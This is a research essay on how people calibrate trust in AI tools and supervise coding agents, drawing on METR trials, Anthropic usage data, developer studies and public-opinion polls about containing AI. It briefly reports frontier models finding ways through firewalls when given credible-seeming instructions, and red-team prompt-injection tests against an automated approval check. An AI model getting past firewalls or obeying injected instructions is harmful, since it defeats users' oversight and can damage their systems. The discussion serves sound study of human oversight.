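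Hümmer and colleagues also cite earlier research that found fluent explanations make people more confident even when the answer is wrong. A clear explanation is some evidence that a human expert understands a problem, since most people struggle to explain what they don't understand. A language model can explain a wrong answer just as clearly, so the habit of trusting clear explanations, which works fairly well with colleagues, can mislead AI users.

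### Misjudging how much a tool helps

Users can also misjudge how much time an AI tool saves them, and experience may do little to correct this. In a randomised trial in the first half of 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI for each. The developers had worked on the projects for five years on average and mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

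Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers were experts in their own code and had just done the work, yet they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The developers could not correct their mistake because someone who finishes a task with AI in two hours never learns how long it would have taken without AI. Waiting for an answer may also feel easier than writing code, even when it takes longer. In the formula, a slow result has a visibility close to zero because it does not look like a failure.

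The trial's speed result is now out of date. METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original study and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Since AI probably helped most with those tasks, METR thinks the true benefit was larger and that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026.

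People who refuse to work without AI also lose the chance to compare working with and without it, which makes it harder to calibrate their trust. One developer told METR that doing too much "the old fashioned way" was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The developer may be right about the difference, but someone who always uses AI can only judge it against an old memory of how long the work took without it.

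In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the effect of AI on their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said the value of their work had grown by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. People may use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building an interactive dashboard that a research project could do without. Those who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains in value. This might be because they were better at using it, because people who benefit more use it more, or because they were more likely to overestimate their gains.

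METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates, though they may have overcorrected or had work that suits AI less well. If the first explanation is right, they learned to correct their estimates by reading about other people's mistakes rather than from their own daily use.

### Conditions that push trust down or encourage complacency

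The evidence is strongest for workload and variability, which Parasuraman and colleagues manipulated in their experiment. It is weaker for stakes. Horowitz and Kahn note earlier findings that people become more cautious about algorithms as stakes rise, but Anthropic's testers had nothing of their own at risk, and nobody ran the same test with people who did. Skill has mixed effects, since experts can recognise more errors but still become complacent when busy.

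| Condition | Trust more likely to fall towards the tool's true reliability | Complacency more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback speed | Errors show up within minutes | Errors show up months later or never |
| Error visibility | The tool crashes, fails a test or declines to answer | The tool gives a fluent wrong answer |
| Workload | Checking is the user's only task | Checking competes with other work |
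| Variability | Performance changes in ways the user notices | Performance seems steady |
| Stakes | The user would suffer from an error | Errors seem harmless or affect someone else |
| Skill | The user could do the task alone | The user cannot judge the result |

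## How experienced users supervise AI agents

People with more experience of Claude Code approve fewer of its actions one by one, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

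The increases in automatic approval and interruptions look like growing trust and growing suspicion, respectively. Both figures cover all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so even the most experienced of these users had held accounts for no more than five months. To reach 750 sessions in that time, they must have averaged about five a day, so they are certainly heavy users but may not be typical ones.

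### From approving steps to stepping in

Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway through. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic takes as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

But interruptions could rise without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose that users interrupt *m*% of turns when they approve actions manually and *a*% when they approve everything automatically, and that experience changes neither rate. The figures for new and experienced users then give two equations:

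0.8m + 0.2a = 5

0.6m + 0.4a = 9

The solution is *m* = 1 and *a* = 21. If people interrupt 1% of manual turns and 21% of automatic ones, the change in how often they use each mode explains the whole rise. With a smaller difference between the modes, it explains less:

| Interruptions in manual turns | Interruptions in automatic turns | New users overall | Experienced users overall, if only the mix changes |
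|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3% | 13% | 5% | 7% |
| 1% | 21% | 5% | 9% |

Some difference is likely, since a user who approves actions manually can stop the agent by refusing permission. A 21-fold difference seems large, so the mix probably explains only part of the rise. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the interruption rate for each mode.

The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that each mode's share of sessions equals its share of turns. If automatic sessions had half as many turns as manual ones, the rates needed to explain the whole rise would be about 2% for manual turns and 31% for automatic turns, and the automatic rate would be even harder to believe.

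Counting interruptions per turn may also exaggerate the change, because a longer turn gives the user more time to interrupt. For example, if experienced users' turns lasted twice as long as new users', experienced users who interrupted 9% of turns would interrupt slightly less often per minute of work than new users who interrupted 5%.

### Distrust or selection

Experienced users moved away from approving each action, which suggests they had not simply come to distrust the agent. They may still have lost trust in some of its abilities, such as choosing a sensible design, while worrying less about the commands it runs.

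Users' reasons for interrupting agents aren't clear evidence of distrust either. Anthropic had its Claude model classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which could mean the agent had made a mistake or the user had forgotten to tell it something. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In at least 19%, the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements. These figures combine new and experienced users, so they don't show which reasons became more common with experience.

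Automatic approval could become more common with experience even if no one changed their habits, because users who don't use it may be more likely to quit. For example, a group of 100 new users might include 20 who always approve everything automatically and 80 who never do. If all 20 automatic approvers reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the others do, the share who approve automatically will have risen from 20% of the original group to 40% of those who remain.

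Selection might also raise the interruption rate, if people who can correct an agent are more likely to keep using it. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model rated users' expertise at the task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Expertise at a task is different from experience with the tool, but people who repeatedly give up are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

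The rating also shows why an interruption can be a sign of skill. It was based partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. An accountant who stops the agent because it has mishandled a month-end entry may trust it as much as a beginner who misses the error.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The staff were gaining experience during those months, but the tool was also improving, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

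### Better tools and harder jobs

Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder work, a possibility Anthropic mentions. In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, users interrupted more often on more complex tasks, and the agent asked for clarification more often too.

Users who respond to a better tool by giving it harder jobs may not see fewer failures. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard tasks right, and a user gives it 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones. It fails at 16 of them. Its successor gets 95% of easy tasks and 75% of hard ones right, so it would fail at only nine of the same tasks. But the user is impressed and now gives it 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones, and it fails at 17, one more than the old model did.

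In the extreme case, a user who always chose tasks that the current model completes half the time would keep seeing half of them fail, even as models improved. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, completes half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

Failures can waste more time even as they become rarer. If an agent fails at 20% of half-hour jobs and each failure wastes the whole job, the average loss is six minutes per job. If it fails at 10% of four-hour jobs, the average loss is 24 minutes.

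There is good evidence that Claude's users have been giving it more ambitious work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the estimated value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27%, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace. The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share devoted to deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%. Between October and January, the 99.9th percentile of turn length also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and many newcomers brought smaller jobs.

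Harder work leads to more failures when the model stays the same. Anthropic (2026) introduced measures of task complexity and success in *Economic primitives*, a report on how people used Claude in November 2025. The Decoder reported that the success rate fell as the work became more complex.

Even so, success rates in Claude Code sessions that produced code rose between October and April, while the work became more valuable. The rise in difficulty was apparently too small to cancel out the improvement in the tool or in how people used it. But the sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it can't show whether any one user's tasks became harder or failed less often. Also, a model estimated both value and success from transcripts.

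*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared newer and older Claude accounts over a week in February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were seven percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work. The schooling needed to understand users' prompts rose by almost a year for each extra year since they had signed up. The longer-term users were also less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction and more likely to work through it with Claude in several rounds.

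These longer-standing users succeeded about five percentage points more often than newer users. When Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, the gap narrowed to about three points. It should have widened if the longer-standing users had chosen tasks at which Claude failed more often, so their tasks may have been more advanced without being harder for Claude. When Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use, the gap was about four points.

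Anthropic suggests that people learn to use Claude better, but acknowledges that early adopters may differ from later ones and that people who got poor results may have left. Either way, these figures do not support the idea that experienced users are less trusting because they see a higher rate of failure. Experienced users may still see more failures in total because they use the tool more, and those failures may matter more because they happen at work.

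### What professionals delegate

Researchers who have watched or interviewed developers can explain some of what usage data leave unclear. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 developers at work and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. The participants had at least three years' professional experience, though not necessarily with agents.

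The survey respondents thought that agents suited some kinds of work much better than others:

| Kind of work | Called suitable by | Called unsuitable by |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Work with existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 |
| Business logic or domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
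| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks | 0 | 8 |

The same people rated their enjoyment of working with agents at 5.1 out of 6 on average, and reported changing the agent's code about half the time. This shows that people can like a tool a great deal without expecting it to work unaided. The results are from 2025, and agents may now be able to do some of the tasks. Huang and colleagues recruited the respondents through AI-related software projects, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented.

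The developers Huang and colleagues observed gave agents small tasks. Two had written plans of about 70 steps with an agent's help, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at once. Across all 13 developers, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt.

### What they inspect, and when

Nine of the 13 developers were working in their own area of expertise and reviewed every change the agent made. Three others were doing unfamiliar work and were least able to judge the code, which they did not necessarily read. They relied instead on watching the agent's decisions and testing the results, and two of them refused to let it install extra software packages.

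*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found a similar pattern in interviews with 17 agent users, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought they "looked legit", but admitted he was no judge of the language.

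What developers inspected also depended on the code's purpose. One interviewee read and approved every line in serious projects because colleagues would make decisions that relied on him knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demo prototype. The second developer may have trusted the agent equally in both kinds of work but cared less about errors in the prototype.

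Most interview participants never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it ran, which also casts doubt on the idea that experienced users monitor agents as they work. Participants put their effort into writing instructions and plans beforehand and reviewing the results afterwards, often by skimming the changes or checking that the tests passed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that monitoring seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small. They conducted the interviews in July and August 2025, when agents typically worked for shorter periods.

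More recent evidence suggests that developers do not necessarily monitor longer tasks more closely. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers and asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised their agents. The developers treated waiting and monitoring as separate activities. While an agent worked, some planned the next job or supervised another agent, and one said, "I just watch YouTube." Another read the agent's output for a while, did something else, then looked again and stopped the agent if something seemed badly wrong. That would count as an interruption in Claude Code's records, even though the developer had not been watching much of the time.

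Park and colleagues also studied discussions on Reddit from May to August 2026. In the first 30 threads they analysed, they marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work, 204 about planning and 73 about monitoring. These counts are only a rough guide to how people spend their time, since people may have more to say about review than about watching an agent run. Some developers said that a good plan let them leave agents running for days.

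In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57% of the 203 agent users surveyed said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. This could include people who checked the screen only every ten minutes. Half the respondents used agents daily, and the median respondent had used them for a year. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

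Users who review code carefully do not always check the agent's actions carefully. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Code review may not show what an action did, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

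Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did. Some of these developers may have had other protections, such as blocking agents from live systems, but the survey found no link between the autonomy people gave agents and their use of safeguards.

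### What behaviour reveals about trust

Behaviour shows which checks people use, but the same behaviour can come from very different attitudes. People may use automatic approval because of access limits or habit rather than trust, and they might interrupt an agent because they distrust it or because they have just thought of a better idea.

Settings can also change without any change in attitude. When the first figures were collected, Claude Code asked for permission by default, so some users may have turned the prompts off as soon as they found out how. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the prompts with an automated check as the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, unless the user had chosen another default. Many people will have stopped approving actions manually that month without trusting the agent any more than before.

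Differences between people are also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Consistent differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in their answers, while differences between activities accounted for only 2%. Some developers may be more trusting in general, but the differences could also come from how strict their employers are, how valuable their data is or how much time they have.

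According to Anthropic's figures, heavy users as a group have neither stopped intervening nor responded to the agent's failures by returning to step-by-step approval. Usage data alone cannot show whether they trust the agent more or less than when they started. But researchers could test one explanation for the rise in interruptions by randomly assigning new users to start with or without permission prompts. If the group without prompts interrupted far more often from the first day, much of the rise would come from the way people use the tool rather than from anything experience had taught them.

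## Whether perceived power makes people want to contain AI

Containing AI means limiting what it can reach or do, as when a developer keeps an agent away from a live database or a government bans some kinds of AI. A user might restrict an agent because it makes too many mistakes, or because it is so capable that a single mistake could do great harm. In experiments, people find machines more threatening when they seem autonomous, but this does not reliably make them want restrictions. In surveys, frequent users are far more hopeful about AI than other people but only somewhat less likely to want more regulation.

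### When a better system needs tighter limits

The expected loss from using a system is the chance that it fails multiplied by the damage a failure does. If an assistant fails at 10% of tasks and each failure wastes ten minutes, the average loss is one minute per task. If an agent with access to a live database fails at 1% of tasks and each failure takes 100 hours to repair, the average loss is an hour per task, 60 times as much, even though the agent fails a tenth as often.

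To reduce the average loss to one minute per task through reliability alone, the agent would have to fail only once in 6,000 tasks. Its owner could achieve the same reduction by taking away the agent's access to live data, if that cut the repair time for a failure from 100 hours to 100 minutes. If the owner then had to spend 20 minutes per task moving data by hand, the limit would still save a net 39 minutes per task on average. But if a failure took only ten hours to repair without the limit, the limit would save an average of five minutes of repair per task and add 20 minutes of manual work.

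A better model usually fails less often, so greater ability alone does not increase the expected loss. The loss grows only if the damage per failure grows faster than the failure rate falls. Suppose a new version of the agent fails half as often, and its owner is impressed enough to give it control of several databases. If a failure now takes 300 hours to repair, the expected loss rises from 60 minutes to 90.

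An owner can consider an agent highly skilled and still restrict it, just as people can admire a colleague's ability without being sure that the colleague means well.

A user's own expected loss also leaves out harm to other people. If an agent saves its user half an hour per task but makes the user's customers lose an hour on average, the user has no selfish reason to restrict it. The customers cannot change its settings, so they may want a law to restrict it.

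### Ability as a threat

People may also react to powerful machines without weighing probabilities. Psychologists who study relations between groups distinguish realistic threats, which concern jobs, resources and safety, from identity threats, which concern what makes a group distinctive. A machine that outperforms humans might pose both.

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* with 311 adults in the United States. Each person watched a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with a robot. Some saw an android with hair, skin and clothing, built to look like its engineer. Others saw a humanoid robot that was clearly a machine. About half of each group heard that new robots could outperform humans at tasks such as weightlifting and chess, while the rest heard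 only that robots could do these tasks.

| | Android that outperforms humans | Android, no comparison | Humanoid that outperforms humans | Humanoid, no comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to jobs, resources and safety (1–7) | 4.88 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 4.49 |
| Threat to human identity (1–7) | 4.56 | 3.87 | 3.65 | 3.74 |
| Support for robotics research (1–10) | 5.12 | 5.94 | 5.85 | 5.21 |

Among people who had seen the android, superior ability made robots seem more threatening and reduced support for robotics research by 0.8 points. Among people who had seen the humanoid, superior ability had no significant effect on either kind of threat, and support for research was 0.6 points higher, which was also not significant (p = 0.10). Averaged over the two robots, ability changed support for research by less than a tenth of a point.

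Yogeeswaran and colleagues had expected ability to matter on its own. They suggest that people may see a capable humanoid as a useful machine under human control, while a capable android is hard to tell from a person and could compete with people. But the study used only one robot of each type, so some other feature of the android, such as a repulsive appearance, might explain the result.

A coding agent has no face or body, so the results for the humanoid are probably the better guide to how people react to it. Those results give little reason to think skill alone makes an agent seem threatening. But the participants heard about the robots' abilities in a short video. A programmer who watches an agent finish a week's work in an afternoon gets much more convincing evidence of its ability, and has more reason to worry about their own job.

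### Autonomy as a threat

Autonomy had a clearer effect than ability in a later experiment by three of the same researchers. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed people in the United States a video of robots performing tasks. They presented the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or as able only to follow them. People who saw the autonomous robots considered robots in general a greater threat to jobs, resources, safety and human identity. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

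The researchers found that perceived threats statistically accounted for the increase in opposition, and that realistic threats often mattered more than identity threats. This supports the idea that people want to restrict powerful machines because they feel threatened. But the researchers varied the video, not the sense of threat, so the analysis can't rule out that something else about the autonomous robots caused both the sense of threat and the opposition.

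The description also combined autonomy with the ability to disobey. People have good reason to be wary of a machine that can ignore commands, regardless of how it makes them feel about human uniqueness. A coding agent that works alone overnight is autonomous in that nobody directs each step, but its user still expects it to do the job they gave it. The 2017 experiment cannot show whether this milder autonomy would also make people oppose research.

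### More fear without more support for bans

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) separated autonomy from sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. In four experiments, 2,702 adults in the United States read about Corion, a fictional assistant that did calculations and summarised information. The autonomous version could turn itself on and choose its own goals. In one example, it gave up its calculations to read about the properties of wind and heat. The version without autonomy stayed off until someone turned it on.

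Participants then rated how harmful robots and AI in general might be, and whether they supported bans on advanced AI. The first experiment varied only autonomy, the second only sentience, and the third and fourth varied both. Participants in the first experiment noticed the difference in autonomy, rating the autonomous Corion's at 75 out of 100, compared with 12 for the other version.

Describing AI as autonomous made it seem slightly more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy, but never significantly increased support for bans. People who thought AI was more harmful were more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. If perceived harm caused that support, descriptions that made AI seem more harmful should have increased it.

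However, it should have done so only slightly. Suppose that the correlation is entirely due to fear causing support for bans. Multiplying autonomy's effect on perceived harm by the correlation then gives the effect one would expect on support for bans. In standard deviations, with some effects calculated from the published test statistics, the results are:

| Experiment | Participants | Effect on perceived harm | Expected effect on support for bans | Size of actual effect | Approximate margin of error |
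|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 254 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.12 | ±0.25 |
| Third | 741 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.06 | ±0.14 |
| Fourth | 1,451 | 0.11 | 0.06 | less than 0.01 | ±0.10 |

In every case, the expected effect is smaller than the margin of error. The experiments therefore show that reading about one autonomous assistant has little or no effect on support for bans, but they do not rule out an effect of fear. In the fourth and largest experiment, any effect of autonomy was probably no bigger than a tenth of a standard deviation.

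The correlation also does not prove that fear leads to support for bans. Someone who dislikes AI for any reason, such as its effect on art or electricity prices, may agree both that it is harmful and that governments should ban it.

The choice of policies may also have hidden an effect. The questions covered bans on sentient AI and "AI-enhanced humans", among other things. A reader alarmed by Corion's independence might want a reliable off switch but see no reason to ban AI-enhanced humans.

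Corion also wasn't very powerful. Both versions did the same office work, and the autonomous one used its freedom for reading. The experiments varied how independent the assistant was but hardly varied how much damage it could do, which the rational case for limits depends on. Most participants also used AI only occasionally, so heavy users might react differently.

Sentience had even less consistent effects. It increased support for bans in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the third experiment may have differed because it took place after ChatGPT's release, or because it explicitly labelled autonomy and sentience as separate.

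The claim is that perceived power makes people feel threatened, and that feeling threatened makes them want restrictions. The experiments support the first part for autonomy, though the effect was small for Corion. The evidence for the second part is mixed, since opposition to research rose in 2017 but support for bans did not rise in the newer experiments. This may be partly because opposing research is a smaller step than supporting a worldwide ban.

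### Trust, risk and support for regulation

Surveys can ask about policies that deal with AI's power more directly. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,099 adults in the United States to the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The survey asked about bans on AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Average support was 4.7 out of 7 for bans and 4.8 for slowing AI development.

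People who trusted AI more were less likely to want either policy. Each standard deviation of additional trust was associated with 0.37 standard deviations less support for a slowdown and 0.39 less for bans, after controlling for demographics, exposure to AI, and trust in governments and AI companies. When Bullock and colleagues also controlled for perceived risk, the figures for trust fell by more than half, to 0.18 and 0.16. Perceived risk was more strongly related to policy support than trust was, at 0.49 for a slowdown and 0.59 for bans.

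If these relationships were causal, a heavy user who lost trust in AI would support restrictions more, mainly if they also came to see AI as more dangerous. But each person answered the survey only once, so it cannot show what happens when someone's trust changes.

It did not measure perceived power, either. People rated their agreement with statements such as "I trust chatbots". Someone might disagree because chatbots get facts wrong or because they seem dangerously persuasive, so a low trust score could come from a person who thinks AI is weak or from one who thinks it is strong.

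Support for containment also depends on whether people think it would work. People more confident in governments' ability to regulate AI supported both policies more (0.23 for a slowdown and 0.20 for bans), once the researchers adjusted for the other kinds of trust. Without that adjustment there was almost no relationship, because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI and the companies that make it. Someone might therefore regard AI as extremely powerful but oppose regulation because they expect governments to do it badly.

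People with more exposure to AI were less supportive of a slowdown, by 0.16 standard deviations, but this difference disappeared when Bullock and colleagues accounted for trust. People with more exposure also trusted AI more (a correlation of 0.49), which seems to explain their lower support. Among people with equal trust, those with more exposure were slightly more supportive of bans (0.09), but not after the researchers also accounted for perceived risk. The exposure measure combined contact with AI systems and exposure to news or stories about AI, so a high score does not necessarily mean heavy use.

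By autumn 2026, large majorities of Americans were uneasy about AI's progress. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% supported standards without being concerned about human survival.

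Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans. If he is right, people may fear the power that AI gives to other people. A user can't reduce that danger by restricting their own agent, so even someone whose tools have never caused them trouble has a reason to want regulation.

### What frequent users want

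People who use AI generally support its development more than people who don't. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 1,330 adults in the United States. Support for further development was 0.86 points higher on a seven-point scale among people who had used an AI tool such as ChatGPT, and their concern about specific applications was 0.26 points lower. The published estimates adjust for attitudes to science and innovation, among other things, but not for age, and younger people tend both to use AI more and to trust it more. The estimates also seem to compare users with non-users, so they may not apply to the difference between heavy and light use.

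More recent polls do separate frequent users from the rest. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports these results from October:

| | Frequent users | Infrequent users and non-users | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hopeful than anxious about AI | 40% | 11% | 27% |
| More anxious than hopeful | 26% | 58% | 40% |
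| Want more regulation of AI | 62% | not listed | 66% |

We can estimate the missing figure. The percentages in the first two rows imply that frequent users make up about 55% of adults. For the overall figure to be 66%, about 71% of other adults must want more regulation. Frequent users are therefore 32 points less likely than other adults to be mainly anxious about AI, but only about nine points less likely to want more regulation.

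Among frequent users, 62% want more regulation but only 26% are mainly anxious, so at least 36% want more regulation without being mainly anxious. Even among people who love AI, 57% want more regulation, so people can evidently like a technology and still want rules for it.

Worry is also common among daily users. In a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Daily users made up 27% of the sample, so about 51% of everyone else must have been worried, only three points more. Navigator Research found a much larger difference in anxiety, but the results are compatible because it asked which feeling was stronger. A daily user can be worried about AI and still be more hopeful than anxious.

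In the Rutgers survey, 59% of all adults thought governments should regulate AI strictly because of its potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to encourage innovation. Confidence in AI had little to do with these preferences, at least when comparing political parties. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Republicans confident that AI would act in the public interest rose from 45% to 56%, while the share of Democrats fell from 56% to 44%. Yet similar shares of Republicans (57%) and Democrats (62%) wanted strict regulation.

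People also wanted to limit AI's role in important decisions. Fewer than one in ten would let it make final decisions on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision, although 34% would let it assist with hiring. This fits the rational case, in which limits should tighten as the possible damage grows, but it doesn't show that people want these limits because AI is powerful. They may think it is too unreliable to judge a job application, or that a person should make such decisions however reliable AI becomes.

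Daily users may not have an accurate idea of AI's power. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and all adults got 48%. If perceived power does affect whether people want to contain AI, heavy use may change how confident they are in their opinions more than how accurate those opinions are.

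Experts tend to be less keen on strong restrictions than the public. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the American public about AI that could have experiences of its own. Two thirds of the researchers disagreed with government bans on such systems, compared with 41% of the public. Immediate regulation had the support of 41% of the researchers and 66% of the public. AI researchers know more about the technology, but they also have careers that a ban might end, and they may have gone into the field because they already liked AI.

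Like the surveys of trust described earlier, these cannot show whether using AI changes people's views, because people who dislike AI tend to avoid it. "More regulation" could also mean anything from labeling AI-generated pictures to halting development.

### Limiting an agent and limiting an industry

Practical containment restricts a system that someone uses, for example by denying it access to passwords. This mostly burdens the user, who can usually lift the restriction in minutes. Political containment restricts what companies may build or sell, or how anyone may use it, so it also affects people who disagree with it.

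Willison's reaction to recent models is an example of the practical kind. In August 2026, he wrote that frontier models had been "astonishingly effective" at finding ways through firewalls when their instructions appeared to come from a credible source. Because the models had become so capable, he planned to put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. He did not call for regulation in the post, and two months later he was still giving agents long jobs.

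There was still reason for caution despite good test results. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's automated check against prompt injection, and none of 720 attempted attacks succeeded with its newest models. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. If each successful attack caused 100 hours of damage, the average loss at that rate would be 25 minutes per attempt. The attempts also came from only 72 scenarios, while a real attacker can invent new ones. Willison described one that he thought the check might not stop.

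Willison is one unusually well-informed user, and he was describing an intention. Other developers may not respond to danger the same way. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of incidents were less careful about approving actions.

People who restrict their own AI agents could become either less or more likely to support laws that restrict AI. A developer whose agents cannot reach anything valuable has less to fear personally and might see no need for new laws. Another might take the same precautions, notice that most colleagues don't, and conclude that only a rule would protect customers. A company may also prefer a rule if restricting its agents makes it slower than its rivals, because the rule would slow them all equally.

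To find out how perceived power affects heavy users, researchers would have to measure it separately from trust and record both the access people give their agents and the laws they support. They could show a random half of the users convincing evidence that a new model is much more capable, then compare how the two halves set up their agents for the same job. If the users who saw the evidence gave the model less access, perceived power would be making them more cautious. If they gave it more, their confidence in its ability would be outweighing any fear of what it could do. These users might also stop approving each action but keep the model away from live data, as Willison's plans suggest he would.

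## What this means for overseeing AI in use

A user who no longer approves each of an agent's actions might be supervising it better or worse than before. Neither the user's stated trust nor their approval rate will show which. To tell, someone has to check whether the user stops dangerous actions and lets safe ones through.

Suppose an agent asks for approval of 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and two reviewers each approve 970:

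| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 20 | 3 |
| Dangerous actions approved | 0 | 17 |
| Safe actions blocked | 10 | 27 |
| Safe actions approved | 970 | 953 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Someone who refused 30 actions at random would usually block at most one dangerous action. The second reviewer therefore has some skill, but still let 17 dangerous actions go ahead.

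Counting correct decisions would also be misleading. The second reviewer was right about 956 actions, while someone who approved everything without looking would be right about 980. By that measure, the second reviewer is worse than no reviewer, despite having stopped three dangerous actions.

Approvals are also weak evidence of how much users trust a tool. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

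Users' confidence is also a poor guide to whether an agent's work is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they still handed in faulty code in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who often gave agents long tasks found no more faults than others, but better programmers did find more.

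### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Two rates describe oversight better than approvals or confidence do:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

When an agent takes actions, a wrong output is an action the reviewer should have refused. The over-reliance rate is 0% for the first reviewer and 85% for the second. Their under-reliance rates are 1% and 2.8%.

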